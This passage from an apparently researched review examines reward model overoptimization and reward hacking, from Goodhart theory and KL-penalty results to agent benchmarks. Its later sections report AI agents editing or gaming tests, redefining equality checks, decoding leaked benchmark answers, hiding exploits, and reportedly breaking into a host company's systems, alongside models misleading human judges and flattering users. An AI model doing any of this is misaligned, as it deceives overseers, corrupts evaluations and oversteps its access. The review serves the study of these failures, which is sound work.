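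Gao and colleagues link regressional and extremal Goodhart to their fitted curves. Proxy reward grows roughly linearly with distance d. If normally distributed noise were the only problem, gold reward would also grow linearly, but with a lower slope. They therefore use how far α falls below the proxy's slope as a measure of regressional Goodhart, and attribute β, which bends the curve down, mostly to extremal Goodhart. On this reading, larger reward models have a lower β because they are more reliable on unusual outputs. Causal Goodhart would look much like regressional Goodhart in their data.

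The effects probably don't separate so neatly. If quality were L/2 in the length example, the reward model would overestimate the value of length everywhere. This systematic error contains no noise, yet it would show up entirely as a shortfall in α. Some kinds of pure noise, meanwhile, do bend the curve down. The coefficients are therefore useful for describing a curve, but they can't identify what caused it.

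### Noise with heavy tails

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study noise that is independent of quality but doesn't follow a bell curve. In their simplest case, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the noise follows an exponential distribution, so each additional point of noise reduces the likelihood by the same factor. An output of quality 0.9 is then more likely to reach a score of 5 than an output of quality 0.1, and the ratio is exactly the same for a score of 50. Above 1, a higher score therefore adds no information about quality, and average quality stays constant as the score rises.

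Now suppose the noise follows a power law, so that the chance of noise above x shrinks like, for example, 1/x³. To score 1,000, the better output needs noise of 999.1 and the worse one needs 999.9. These are almost equally likely, so a score of 1,000 is hardly any evidence of quality. As selection gets stronger, average quality rises at first and then falls back toward the average for unselected outputs. Quality declines even though the error is unrelated to it. The scores are still wrong in a predictable direction, because the very highest scores are weaker evidence of quality than merely high ones.

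The shape of the noise matters a great deal. If a proxy has a 0.99 correlation with quality and the noise follows a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb is to select no more narrowly than the top 14% of outputs. With bell-shaped noise and the same correlation, they estimate that selection can go as far as about the top one in 50 billion.

If a reward model's errors are unrelated to quality across the initial policy's outputs, selecting for high scores can't push average quality below its starting level, even when the errors are heavy-tailed. A better output is always at least as likely as a worse one to reach a high score, so selection never favors worse outputs. Reward hacking, as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, therefore requires errors that are related to quality in some way.

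### Why a KL limit may not help

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL limit can fail to contain overoptimization when the reward model's error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. For any KL limit, however small, and any target reward, however high, some policy within the limit has an average proxy reward above the target. If true quality is not heavy-tailed, this policy's outputs can be barely better than the initial policy's.

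The proof constructs such a policy by making a few outputs with very high proxy rewards slightly more common. Suppose the chance of a proxy reward above x is 1/x³ for x above 1, so the initial average is 1.5. One in a trillion outputs then scores above 10,000. If the policy raises their share to one in a thousand and is otherwise unchanged, the average proxy reward rises to about 16.5, with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats. Raising the share of outputs that score above a million to one in 100,000 gives the same gain with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. If scores were bell-shaped, Mroueh's limit implies that 0.02 nats could raise the average by at most 0.2 standard deviations.

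The new policy produces the same outputs as the old one 999 times in 1,000, so its true quality barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, by which they mean that all the optimization achieved nothing, not that the outputs became harmful. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training would find one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that KL divergence and proxy reward would grow together during training.

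They also prove that if the error and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then the expected quality of the ideal policy grows without limit as the KL penalty approaches zero.

To find out which case applies, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores looked approximately normal for the larger one on 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model, and for the smaller one on random strings of tokens. The larger one's scores on random strings were harder to classify. Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. The best sequence they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward while adding 13 nats of KL divergence, a tiny gain for such a large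 divergence. A better search might find more extreme scores, but in these tests heavy tails don't look like the main problem.

Light-tailed, independent errors shouldn't cause the declines that Gao and colleagues found, so those declines need another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the errors were not independent of quality, because the features that earn undeserved proxy reward may also make an output worse. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models might instead have had heavier tails than the open ones.

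Dependence between error and quality can do harm even when the errors average zero at every level of quality. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, quality follows a standard bell curve, and the proxy has noise with variance 4 for outputs whose quality lies between −1 and 1, and no error elsewhere. Outputs with very high scores then almost all come from the noisy middle group, so the quality of the selected outputs levels off at 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1 because better outputs in that group need a smaller error to reach a given score.) In a worse case constructed by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the noise has mean zero and the same variance at every level of quality, but its tails are heaviest for the worst outputs. Optimization then selects worse and worse outputs without limit.

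### What happens to features the proxy ignores?

True quality can also fall because a reward model ignores something that people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which several valuable attributes compete for limited resources. A person wants more of every attribute, but the proxy given to the AI system includes only some of them. The omitted attributes don't raise the proxy score, so the system shifts their resources to the included ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum.

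Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes, which are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose, using invented starting values, that these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources toward the first two, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement quality are at 7.07 each and the other two are at zero.

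The early gains are real, because revenue and engagement quality start out neglected and small sacrifices elsewhere improve them a lot. Each further gain requires a larger sacrifice. The proxy measures both of its attributes perfectly, so measuring them more carefully would not prevent the decline.

The loss in that example is limited. The theorem's result for losses of any size requires that at least one omitted attribute can become bad enough, and that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state. Under those conditions, every proxy that leaves out an attribute eventually does more harm than good.

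This result depends on competition for resources. If the system could hold the omitted attributes constant, a suitable proxy would equal true utility, so every gain would be genuine. It isn't obvious how much attributes compete within a language model's answer. A 100-word answer has to divide its words between reassurance and facts, but a longer one has room for both. Gao and colleagues see a resemblance between this theoretical model and their results, but they didn't measure such a trade-off.

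Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a person can get steady improvement by updating the proxy to cover whichever attributes currently matter most. This requires the system to change the world slowly compared with the updates and to avoid wasting resources. Without the second condition, the best worst-case strategy is to switch the system off immediately.

### How much information does a safe objective need?

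In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain before a highly capable agent can safely maximize the proxy. Their agent knows exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The rewards depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

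Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. A policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or the true reward achieves at best an expected reward of V₀. An agent that fully understands the environment but maximizes a reward function unrelated to the true one achieves at best V̄. In their example, a robot that acts at random falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot that maximizes a random function of its camera images may rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. They assume that V̄ is close to zero and V₀ is well above it, and they call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between the two.

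The theorem states that avoiding catastrophe requires

information in the proxy ≥ (1/p) · KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

The left side is the mutual information between proxy and true reward, in bits. It can't exceed the length of a fixed-length message describing the designer's preferences. On the right, KL is the divergence between two coin flips that come up heads with the given probabilities, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximizes an unrelated function. Each outcome has some chance that a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged over possible environments, and p is the highest of these chances.

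The factor 1/p appears because any one good outcome will probably be out of reach in the actual environment. The proxy therefore has to identify roughly 1/p good outcomes before the agent can expect to reach one.

If V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01, the divergence is 2.3 bits. The proxy then needs 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, if p is one in a million, and about 290 gigabytes if p is one in a trillion. Gao and colleagues' 90,000 training comparisons could supply at most 90,000 bits, because each choice between two outputs conveys at most one bit. But a reward model also starts from a language model trained on a large amount of human writing, which contains a lot of information about what people want.

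### Which assumptions do the work?

In the theorem, the reward of each outcome is an independent random draw, so learning that one outcome is good tells you nothing about the others. People's values are not independent in this way. A second theorem relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same reward, and rewards are independent across groups. The bound has the same form, but p now measures how attainable a whole group is.

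Marklund and colleagues argue that this doesn't help much, using a case in which the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. The answer is very different if a group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The agent can then reach at least one of them 63% of the time, and with the numbers above, the requirement falls from 2.3 million bits to about 4. If "the power grid keeps running" is one group, a capable agent can probably find some way to reach it. Much therefore depends on whether a few broad categories can capture what people value, which the theorem doesn't settle.

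The theorem's bound still applies when the proxy is calibrated. Marklund and colleagues show this for proxies that have been replaced with the expected true reward given the original proxy, a change that never lowers performance. The result is consistent with the argument that a calibrated proxy can't overestimate reward, because the agent gets exactly the reward its proxy predicts, but that prediction is low. A proxy with little information gives nearly all outcomes similarly low ratings, including the ordinary outcomes of leaving things alone, so the agent gives up a decent situation that its proxy undervalues.

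This failure depends on fixing the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. Since V₀ is higher than V̄, ordinary behavior in this model leads to better outcomes than an arbitrary objective does, so the outcomes of ordinary behavior are evidence about what the designer values. The agent knows those outcomes but can't use the evidence because its proxy is fixed. If it instead chose the policy with the highest expected true reward given both the proxy and everything it knew about the environment, its average reward could not fall below V₀, because the uninformed policy would always be an option. The theorem doesn't cover objectives that are updated during use, which the paper names as a possible solution.

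The result also depends on the agent being able to search every attainable outcome, however rare. In the model, a randomly chosen outcome is usually bad, even though ordinary behavior usually leads to a good one. A proxy's largest random errors will therefore mostly fall on bad outcomes, because there are so many of them. Random errors can thus push performance below its starting level in this model, although they can't do so among fresh samples from an initial policy. Best-of-n sampling with a modest n produces mostly ordinary outputs, but a much stronger optimizer could reach the rest.

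Marklund and colleagues' last theorem covers weaker agents, which a KL penalty keeps close to the best uninformed policies, much as in RLHF. If some of those policies sometimes do better than others, then for any positive amount of information, some proxy and some penalty strength give an expected reward above V₀. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". In the proof, the proxy is a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus bell-shaped noise, and the first small step of optimization raises expected reward in proportion to how much the policies differ in true reward.

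The theorem guarantees a gain from the right amount of optimization with a well-constructed proxy, but the gain could be tiny. It doesn't show that every flawed proxy helps at first, and it gives no way to calculate the turning point.

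## Does the pattern hold for other methods, stronger models and human judges?

Gao and colleagues got their curves from two optimization methods, policies of at most 6 billion parameters, and a gold score from another reward model. The rise and fall of the gold score would matter much less if it depended on those choices than if it appeared whenever developers optimized hard for an imperfect score. Researchers have looked for the pattern in methods with no separate reward model, with people as judges, and in far more capable models. The work on capable models mostly uses software tests as the score.

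### Training without a reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, trains the policy on the recorded comparisons themselves. It uses the fact that, under a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each output's initial probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. Solving for the reward r of an output A gives

r(A) = β · log(π(A)/π₀(A)) + constant

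where π₀(A) is the output's probability under the initial policy and π(A) its probability under the optimized one. The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. Every policy therefore has an implicit reward, and developers can adjust the policy until its implicit reward predicts the choices people made.

The smaller β is, the further the policy has to move to produce a given difference in implicit reward. For the implicit reward of A to exceed that of B by 1, the odds of writing A rather than B must grow about sevenfold at β = 0.5 and about 22,000-fold at β = 0.1.

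In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using seven values of β for each method. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each policy's summaries of 256 new posts with human-written ones, and the policy's win rate served in place of gold reward.

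Win rates rose with KL divergence and then fell under all three methods. Many of the policies that reached the highest KL divergence did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. Training had not yet repeated any comparisons, so memorizing repeated examples can't explain the decline. The researchers saw a similar rise and fall for DPO and SLiC with another model, Gemma2-2b, and another set of comparisons.

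IPO was the least prone to overoptimization, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline. DPO's loss keeps shrinking as the preferred answer's lead grows, so training keeps pushing the policy further. IPO's loss is smallest at a fixed lead and rises if the lead grows beyond it.

The reinforcement learning formula, d(α − β log d), had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. Here β is the fitted coefficient, not the penalty. But a quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n sampling, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. With 256 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which makes similar curves hard to tell apart. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence for any particular formula, though it is good evidence that the win rate rises and then falls.

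This kind of training never scores new outputs, so the policy can't search for answers that a reward model overrates, and the decline needs a different explanation. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that the comparisons don't determine how often the policy should write answers that nobody has judged. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, the initial policy writes the first two equally often, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one vote for the second over the first. Any policy that keeps the first two equally likely fits these votes as well as possible. It could write each of them 50% of the time, or it could write each of them 0.5% of the time and the third answer, which nobody has judged, 99% of the time.

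In one test, a small network learned to choose a path through a tree from a single comparison between two paths. After training, it put much of its probability on paths that were not in the comparison. Real datasets also cover only a tiny part of what a policy could write, so the implicit reward for everything else depends on how the policy happens to generalize.

Policies trained with DPO tend to write longer and longer answers, so the researchers tested whether length explained the decline by adding a length correction to the 2.8-billion-parameter model's training. The correction changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but the decline remained and may have become worse. The implicit reward's accuracy on comparisons didn't help detect the decline either, because among models of the same size it had no clear relationship with the win rate.

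### Summaries rated by people

Two years before Gao and colleagues' paper, Stiennon and colleagues found the same pattern with human judges. They used PPO to optimize several policies against an early version of their reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the reward model predicted further gains while the labelers' ratings fell, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with those ratings.

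The most heavily optimized policy had a KL divergence of about 250 nats, far more than was usual for the team. The PPO policies they listed elsewhere in the project had between 1.8 and 19 nats.

The team also had people judge best-of-n sampling up to n = 2,048, or 6.6 nats. They compared their reward models with ROUGE, a program that scores a summary by counting the words and phrases it shares with a reference summary. When they optimized for ROUGE, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level, then fell faster. Best-of-n sampling and PPO produced summaries of similar quality when their average proxy rewards were equal, although PPO had moved further from the initial policy. That agrees with Gao and colleagues' later graphs of gold reward against proxy reward, which used no human judges.

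These labelers were well placed to notice bad summaries. Each summary was shorter than 48 tokens (about 35 words), and the labelers could read the whole post. The researchers trained them, answered their questions in a chat room and checked their work. Labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, and researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

In an earlier project with less supervision, by contrast, labelers gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor, so a curve based on those ratings would have shown success.

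### Answers that judges can't easily check

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured what happens when people find it hard to check a model's answers. (This is a different group from the Wen and colleagues who studied reward model accuracy.) They chose two tasks with known correct answers so they could compare human approval with whether the answers were correct.

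In the first task, a model with 7 billion parameters read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. The 35 judges, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers trained the model with PPO against two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers.

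In the second task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each one. There weren't enough human judgements to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. They chose this reward because the students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Of the two tasks, only question answering used learned reward models.

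| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

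Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so changes in the mix of right and wrong answers don't affect it. Judges of the task-specific policy ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Carelessness doesn't explain this. The judges of answers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the judges of programs spent slightly longer on the optimized policy's work (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of the judges got worse, depending on the setting. When the researchers trained policies on the correct answers instead, correctness improved and wrong answers misled the judges much less often. The flawed reward was therefore responsible, not reinforcement learning itself.

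The programming task also shows how closely a proxy's errors can match a judge's. The students' verdicts correlated more strongly with whether a program passed the two easy tests (0.59) than with whether it was correct (0.49), and they correlated with one another at 0.63. A policy that learned to pass the easy tests was therefore also learning to satisfy the students. In one example, the optimized policy's program passed every test that a judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full test suite. The initial policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the suite but failed the judge's first test.

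The study has only two points on each curve, before and after training, so it can't locate a turning point. True quality was flat. The models were also small, and judges with more time or better tools would probably have caught more of the errors.

### A gold judge is another proxy

A measured curve turns down only if the judge notices the damage. In the previous section's example, the reward model gives each answer a score equal to its length L, while true quality is L − L²/4. Suppose, for example, that a judge also likes length and penalizes excess only half as much, rating each answer L − L²/8.

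| n | True quality | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 | −0.13 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 1.20 |
| 30 | 0.94 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 1.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.58 | 1.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 1.99 |
| 100,000 | −0.44 | 1.97 |

True quality peaks near n = 30, but the judge's ratings keep rising until n is above 10,000, by which point most of the gain in true quality has disappeared. An experimenter who stopped at n = 1,000 would report steady improvement. A judge who didn't penalize excess length at all would never record a decline.

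When a judge's ratings fall while the proxy reward rises, the experimenter knows that the judge and the proxy disagree. Ratings that keep rising are harder to interpret, because either the outputs are improving or the judge makes the same errors as the proxy. This limits the synthetic experiments, which can't detect where the gold reward model's own labels differ from what people want. As an example of such a difference, Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. They also warn that reward models' errors may be substantially correlated, which could keep the synthetic results from applying to real settings.

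The same doubt applies to Rafailov and colleagues' use of GPT-4 Turbo, although the scores it gave did fall. Wen, Zhong and colleagues avoided the problem by using test suites averaging 34 tests per program and answers that people had worked out without time limits, but few chatbot requests come with tests or reference answers like these.

### Does a larger policy overoptimize sooner?

To test whether a more capable policy finds a reward model's flaws faster, Gao and colleagues optimized policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model, then repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter reward model. The larger policy started at a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. The researchers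 used that gap to measure how much a policy exploits the proxy, and by this measure the larger policy exploited it no more than the smaller one. The larger policy also moved less far from its starting point in the same number of training steps.

They suggest a possible reason. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty resembles Bayesian updating, with the initial policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A larger model may have a better prior, meaning a more accurate picture of how people answer, without optimizing any harder against the reward model.

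Two model sizes that differ by a factor of five can't establish a trend, and the researchers describe this part of their work as brief. The comparison could also miss an abrupt change at some higher level of capability. Pan and colleagues had found such changes in some simpler environments.

Rafailov and colleagues' results seem to show the opposite, with smaller models overoptimizing more. Their 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL divergences than the larger ones under the same settings, and began to overoptimize almost immediately. But in direct preference training, one network is both the policy and the implicit reward model, so a larger network improves both at once. The better reward model alone could explain the difference, since Gao and colleagues had found that larger reward models are more robust to optimization. Neither experiment tests the case that worries safety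 researchers most, where the policy becomes far more capable and the reward model does not.

### Do more capable agents cheat more often?

Evidence about much more capable models comes mainly from agents, which are language models that edit files, run commands and browse the web over many steps. In nearly all of these studies, the score comes from a test suite or another program, not from a learned reward model. A test suite's flaws are gaps in what it checks, not statistical errors. An agent can often read the tests and sometimes edit them. These studies can show whether capable models exploit a flawed score, but they don't extend the curves of gold reward against KL divergence.

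In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) concludes that results are mixed on whether more capable models reward hack more often. The disagreement has a lot to do with how each study measures reward hacking.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. They told agents to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so an agent could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5, the best performer on the original tasks, cheated on 76% of the larger software tasks in which one test had a wrong expected value, and on 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. The Claude models were an exception to this trend, as Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

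These rates depended heavily on the task, the instructions and the options the model was given. On short programming puzzles with one wrong test, GPT-5 cheated 2.9% of the time. On puzzles with contradictory tests, it cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% with a prompt that told it to stop and explain if a test looked wrong. Giving GPT-5 a way to hand an impossible software task back to a person cut its cheating rate from 54% to 9%.

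*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. Agents built 30 programs, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel, and could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests combined the features. In a database task, for example, the visible tests checked joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test used both in one query. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests. The difference between the visible and hidden pass rates was smaller for stronger models, as ranked by a general knowledge benchmark, but did not reach zero for any model.

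The researchers call this difference the reward hacking gap. A large gap can result from cheating, as with a "compiler" that was really a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs. But a weak model that honestly tries to build a working database and ends up with parts that don't fit together will also have a large gap.

More capable models know more ways to pass an impossible test, which raises their cheating rate on ImpossibleBench because the benchmark counts only successful cheating. They also write programs whose parts work together better, which shrinks their gap on SpecBench. These opposite trends could appear even if all the models were equally willing to cheat.

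SpecBench also comes closest to an overoptimization curve for agents, because Zhao and colleagues tracked the gap as agents kept revising their programs. More revision did not close the gap, and in several settings it widened, especially among the worst cases. A wider gap doesn't necessarily mean a worse program, since the hidden score may still be rising, but more slowly than the visible one. The gap also tended to be larger for longer programs. Its 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

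Other evidence suggests that capable models often take shortcuts when they can. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a June 2026 post from the coding company Cursor, Jain used an AI auditor to examine how Claude Opus 4.8 Max solved problems from SWE-bench Pro. This benchmark is built from real bugs that developers had already fixed. In 63% of its successful solutions, the model had retrieved the published fix instead of working it out. Scores dropped sharply when Cursor blocked access to the repository's history and most of the internet. An engineer with a real bug would be right to look for an existing fix, so this behavior is clearer evidence that the benchmark scores are unreliable than that the model has bad intentions.

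According to Rogero, Cursor found that more capable models generally hacked more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. The evaluation group METR reported in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had run on the same software tasks. Rogero also cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models that behaved well on standard tasks could start hacking on harder versions. This makes it difficult to compare models over time. Old tasks are easier for a new model, so it has less need to cheat on them, but its developers also give it harder tasks.

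### Scaling up under training

All of these studies compare finished models that developers trained in different and mostly unpublished ways. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained one family of models themselves, at four sizes from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. The models moved through small grid worlds drawn in text characters. Each world had an observed reward, which training increased, and a hidden reward, which measured what the designers wanted.

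Reinforcement learning raised the observed reward without improving the hidden one, and sometimes made the hidden one worse. The gap between the two widened at every model size. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the models' initial competence. In their account, a model that starts with a decent way to collect reward settles on it before trying the safer alternatives.

They also tested larger models that had not been trained on these worlds. In a boat race where the intended behavior was to complete laps, GPT-5-mini moved back and forth between two squares to collect the same reward repeatedly, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking sailed around the course. On another task, the same Qwen model got a high hidden reward for not resisting being switched off, but it did so by accident, since its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the off switch for an item to pick up.

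The prompts did not tell the models what the designers wanted, so part of the gap may exist because the models misunderstood the task. When the researchers told another Qwen model to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22, still well short of the 48 that the Thinking model reached without that instruction.

### More elaborate exploits

There is clearer evidence that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways. In Rogero's early examples, systems stumbled on hacks by trial and error, such as a boat in a video game that circled to collect bonuses and never finished the race. In 2025, Zhong and colleagues found agents that redefined what "equal" meant in a program so that any comparison with the expected answer came out true. Other agents counted how many times a test had called a function and changed the result accordingly. OpenAI's models used a wide mix of such tricks,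 while the Claude models mostly edited the tests.

The 2026 cases involve longer plans. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, found the encrypted answers online and decoded them. Anthropic documented two successes and sixteen failed attempts. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In July, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had been assigned.

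These are individual cases, not a measured trend, and evaluators examine the newest models most closely. Part of the change also comes from developers giving models more access, since the agent that steered the boat in the video game could not use the internet. But the later exploits also required skills that earlier models lacked, such as recognizing a benchmark from its questions and writing code to decrypt its answers.

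Rogero's review includes one recent case with a learned reward model, which favored answers that mentioned goblins. The policy needed no sophistication to exploit that error, since it only had to use a word more often. It is still uncertain how well the findings about agents carry over to reward models. A policy that drifts toward whatever scores well may behave like Gao and colleagues' two policies, which had the same turning point despite their different sizes. A policy that can work out how its grader operates could deliberately produce a rare, overrated output that best-of-n sampling would need thousands of samples to find.

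## Which errors come out, and were they there before?

A fall in gold reward shows that the outputs got worse but not how. To find out, experimenters have to read the outputs or count particular features in them. The errors researchers report most often are excessive length, agreement with whatever the user believes, and an overconfident style. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds made-up reasoning, which a model writes to justify an answer it reached in some other way. Artificial searches have also found meaningless text with very high scores.

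Some of these errors were plain to see before optimization started, so they were never hidden.

### A test for latency

A feature of the outputs, such as flattery, points to a latent error if it meets three conditions:

- The reward model favored the feature before optimization, more than people do.
- The initial policy rarely showed it.
- Its frequency grows with optimization strength.

Ordinary testing will find the feature if the initial policy shows it often. If the feature doesn't become more frequent with optimization against this reward model, something else probably caused the problem.

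Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how the conditions fit together. Let p be the share of the initial policy's outputs that have the feature, and let u again be an output's position in the ranking by proxy reward, from 0 to 1. Their result for best-of-n sampling can be rearranged to

frequency at n = p · n · (average of u^(n−1) among outputs with the feature)

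Since u is never more than 1, best-of-n can multiply a feature's frequency by at most n, however much the reward model overrates it.

When n is large, u^(n−1) is close to zero except near the top of the ranking, so only the feature's best-scoring examples matter. This makes it harder to say whether a reward model "favors" a feature. Shapira and colleagues prove that the direction of the effect can reverse as optimization gets stronger. For example, suppose 10% of outputs contain flattery. Of these, 99% score 0 and 1% score 5, while every output without flattery scores 1. Flattering outputs score lower on average (0.05 versus 1), but the highest-scoring outputs are all flattering. The table shows the share of flattering outputs from the best possible policy under a KL penalty of strength β.

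| KL penalty β | Outputs with flattery |
|---|---|
| No optimization | 10% |
| 2 | 7% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 77% |

A developer who stopped at β = 1 would conclude that optimization reduces flattery. Checking the reward model therefore requires looking at the top scores as well as the average, but most published checks use averages or pairs of outputs.

### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three kinds of data. The reward models' scores correlated with answer length at 0.55 to 0.72, although the human and automatic preferences used to train them only slightly favored longer answers. To see how much of the reward gain came from length, the researchers grouped answers by length into 20-token bands and measured the gain within each band.

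| Data | Average length before PPO | After PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions | 100 tokens | 230 tokens | 2% |
| Technical questions | 203 tokens | 257 tokens | 53% |
| Conversations | 59 tokens | 94 tokens | 27% |

On web and technical questions, the lengths before and after PPO hardly overlapped, so the initial policy had rarely written answers as long as the optimized ones. Length increased less consistently with optimization strength. Tripling the KL penalty cut the average web answer from 230 tokens to 120, but technical answers barely changed, perhaps because they were already close to the length limit, and conversational answers got slightly longer. Length therefore meets the test clearly on web questions and only partly on the other two.

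It is less clear whether the extra length did any harm. A simulated judge preferred the optimized web answers to the initial ones 58% of the time. When the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length, the judge still preferred the optimized answers 56% of the time. Either the longer answers were better, or the judge was also biased toward length.

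### Lists, jargon and vague claims

Someone who suspects that a reward model favors a particular feature can test for this before optimizing anything. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, using 100 questions for each. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions had been rewritten. Three people judged each pair.

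The study's four reward models strongly favored lists, but people mostly did too, and the models disagreed with them on only about 15% of pairs. For jargon and for vague claims, the models disagreed with the majority of people more than half the time. The training data had contained only a slight sign of this. When only one of the two answers used jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time.

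These results show that the reward models overrated jargon and vagueness before optimization. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not optimize a policy, so their study doesn't test whether optimization would make either more common.

There is evidence that formatting habits grow under optimization. In best-of-n experiments with a Llama model, *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that lists and bold text became more common as n grew under all four reward models tested. With a reward model deliberately trained on biased data, the share of answers with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%, and the share with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9%. The initial policy already used lists in more than half its answers, so this habit was visible before optimization.

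### Flattery

Sycophancy means flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of the truth. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, comparing its scores for persuasive answers that agreed with a user's misconception and answers that corrected it. The reward model scored the sycophantic answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

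The reward model favored sycophancy in some situations. But Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so the behavior wasn't rare. During reinforcement learning, it became more likely to slant its feedback toward the user's opinion and to repeat the user's mistakes. But repeating the user's mistakes became less common under best-of-n sampling up to n = 32, which used a different initial policy.

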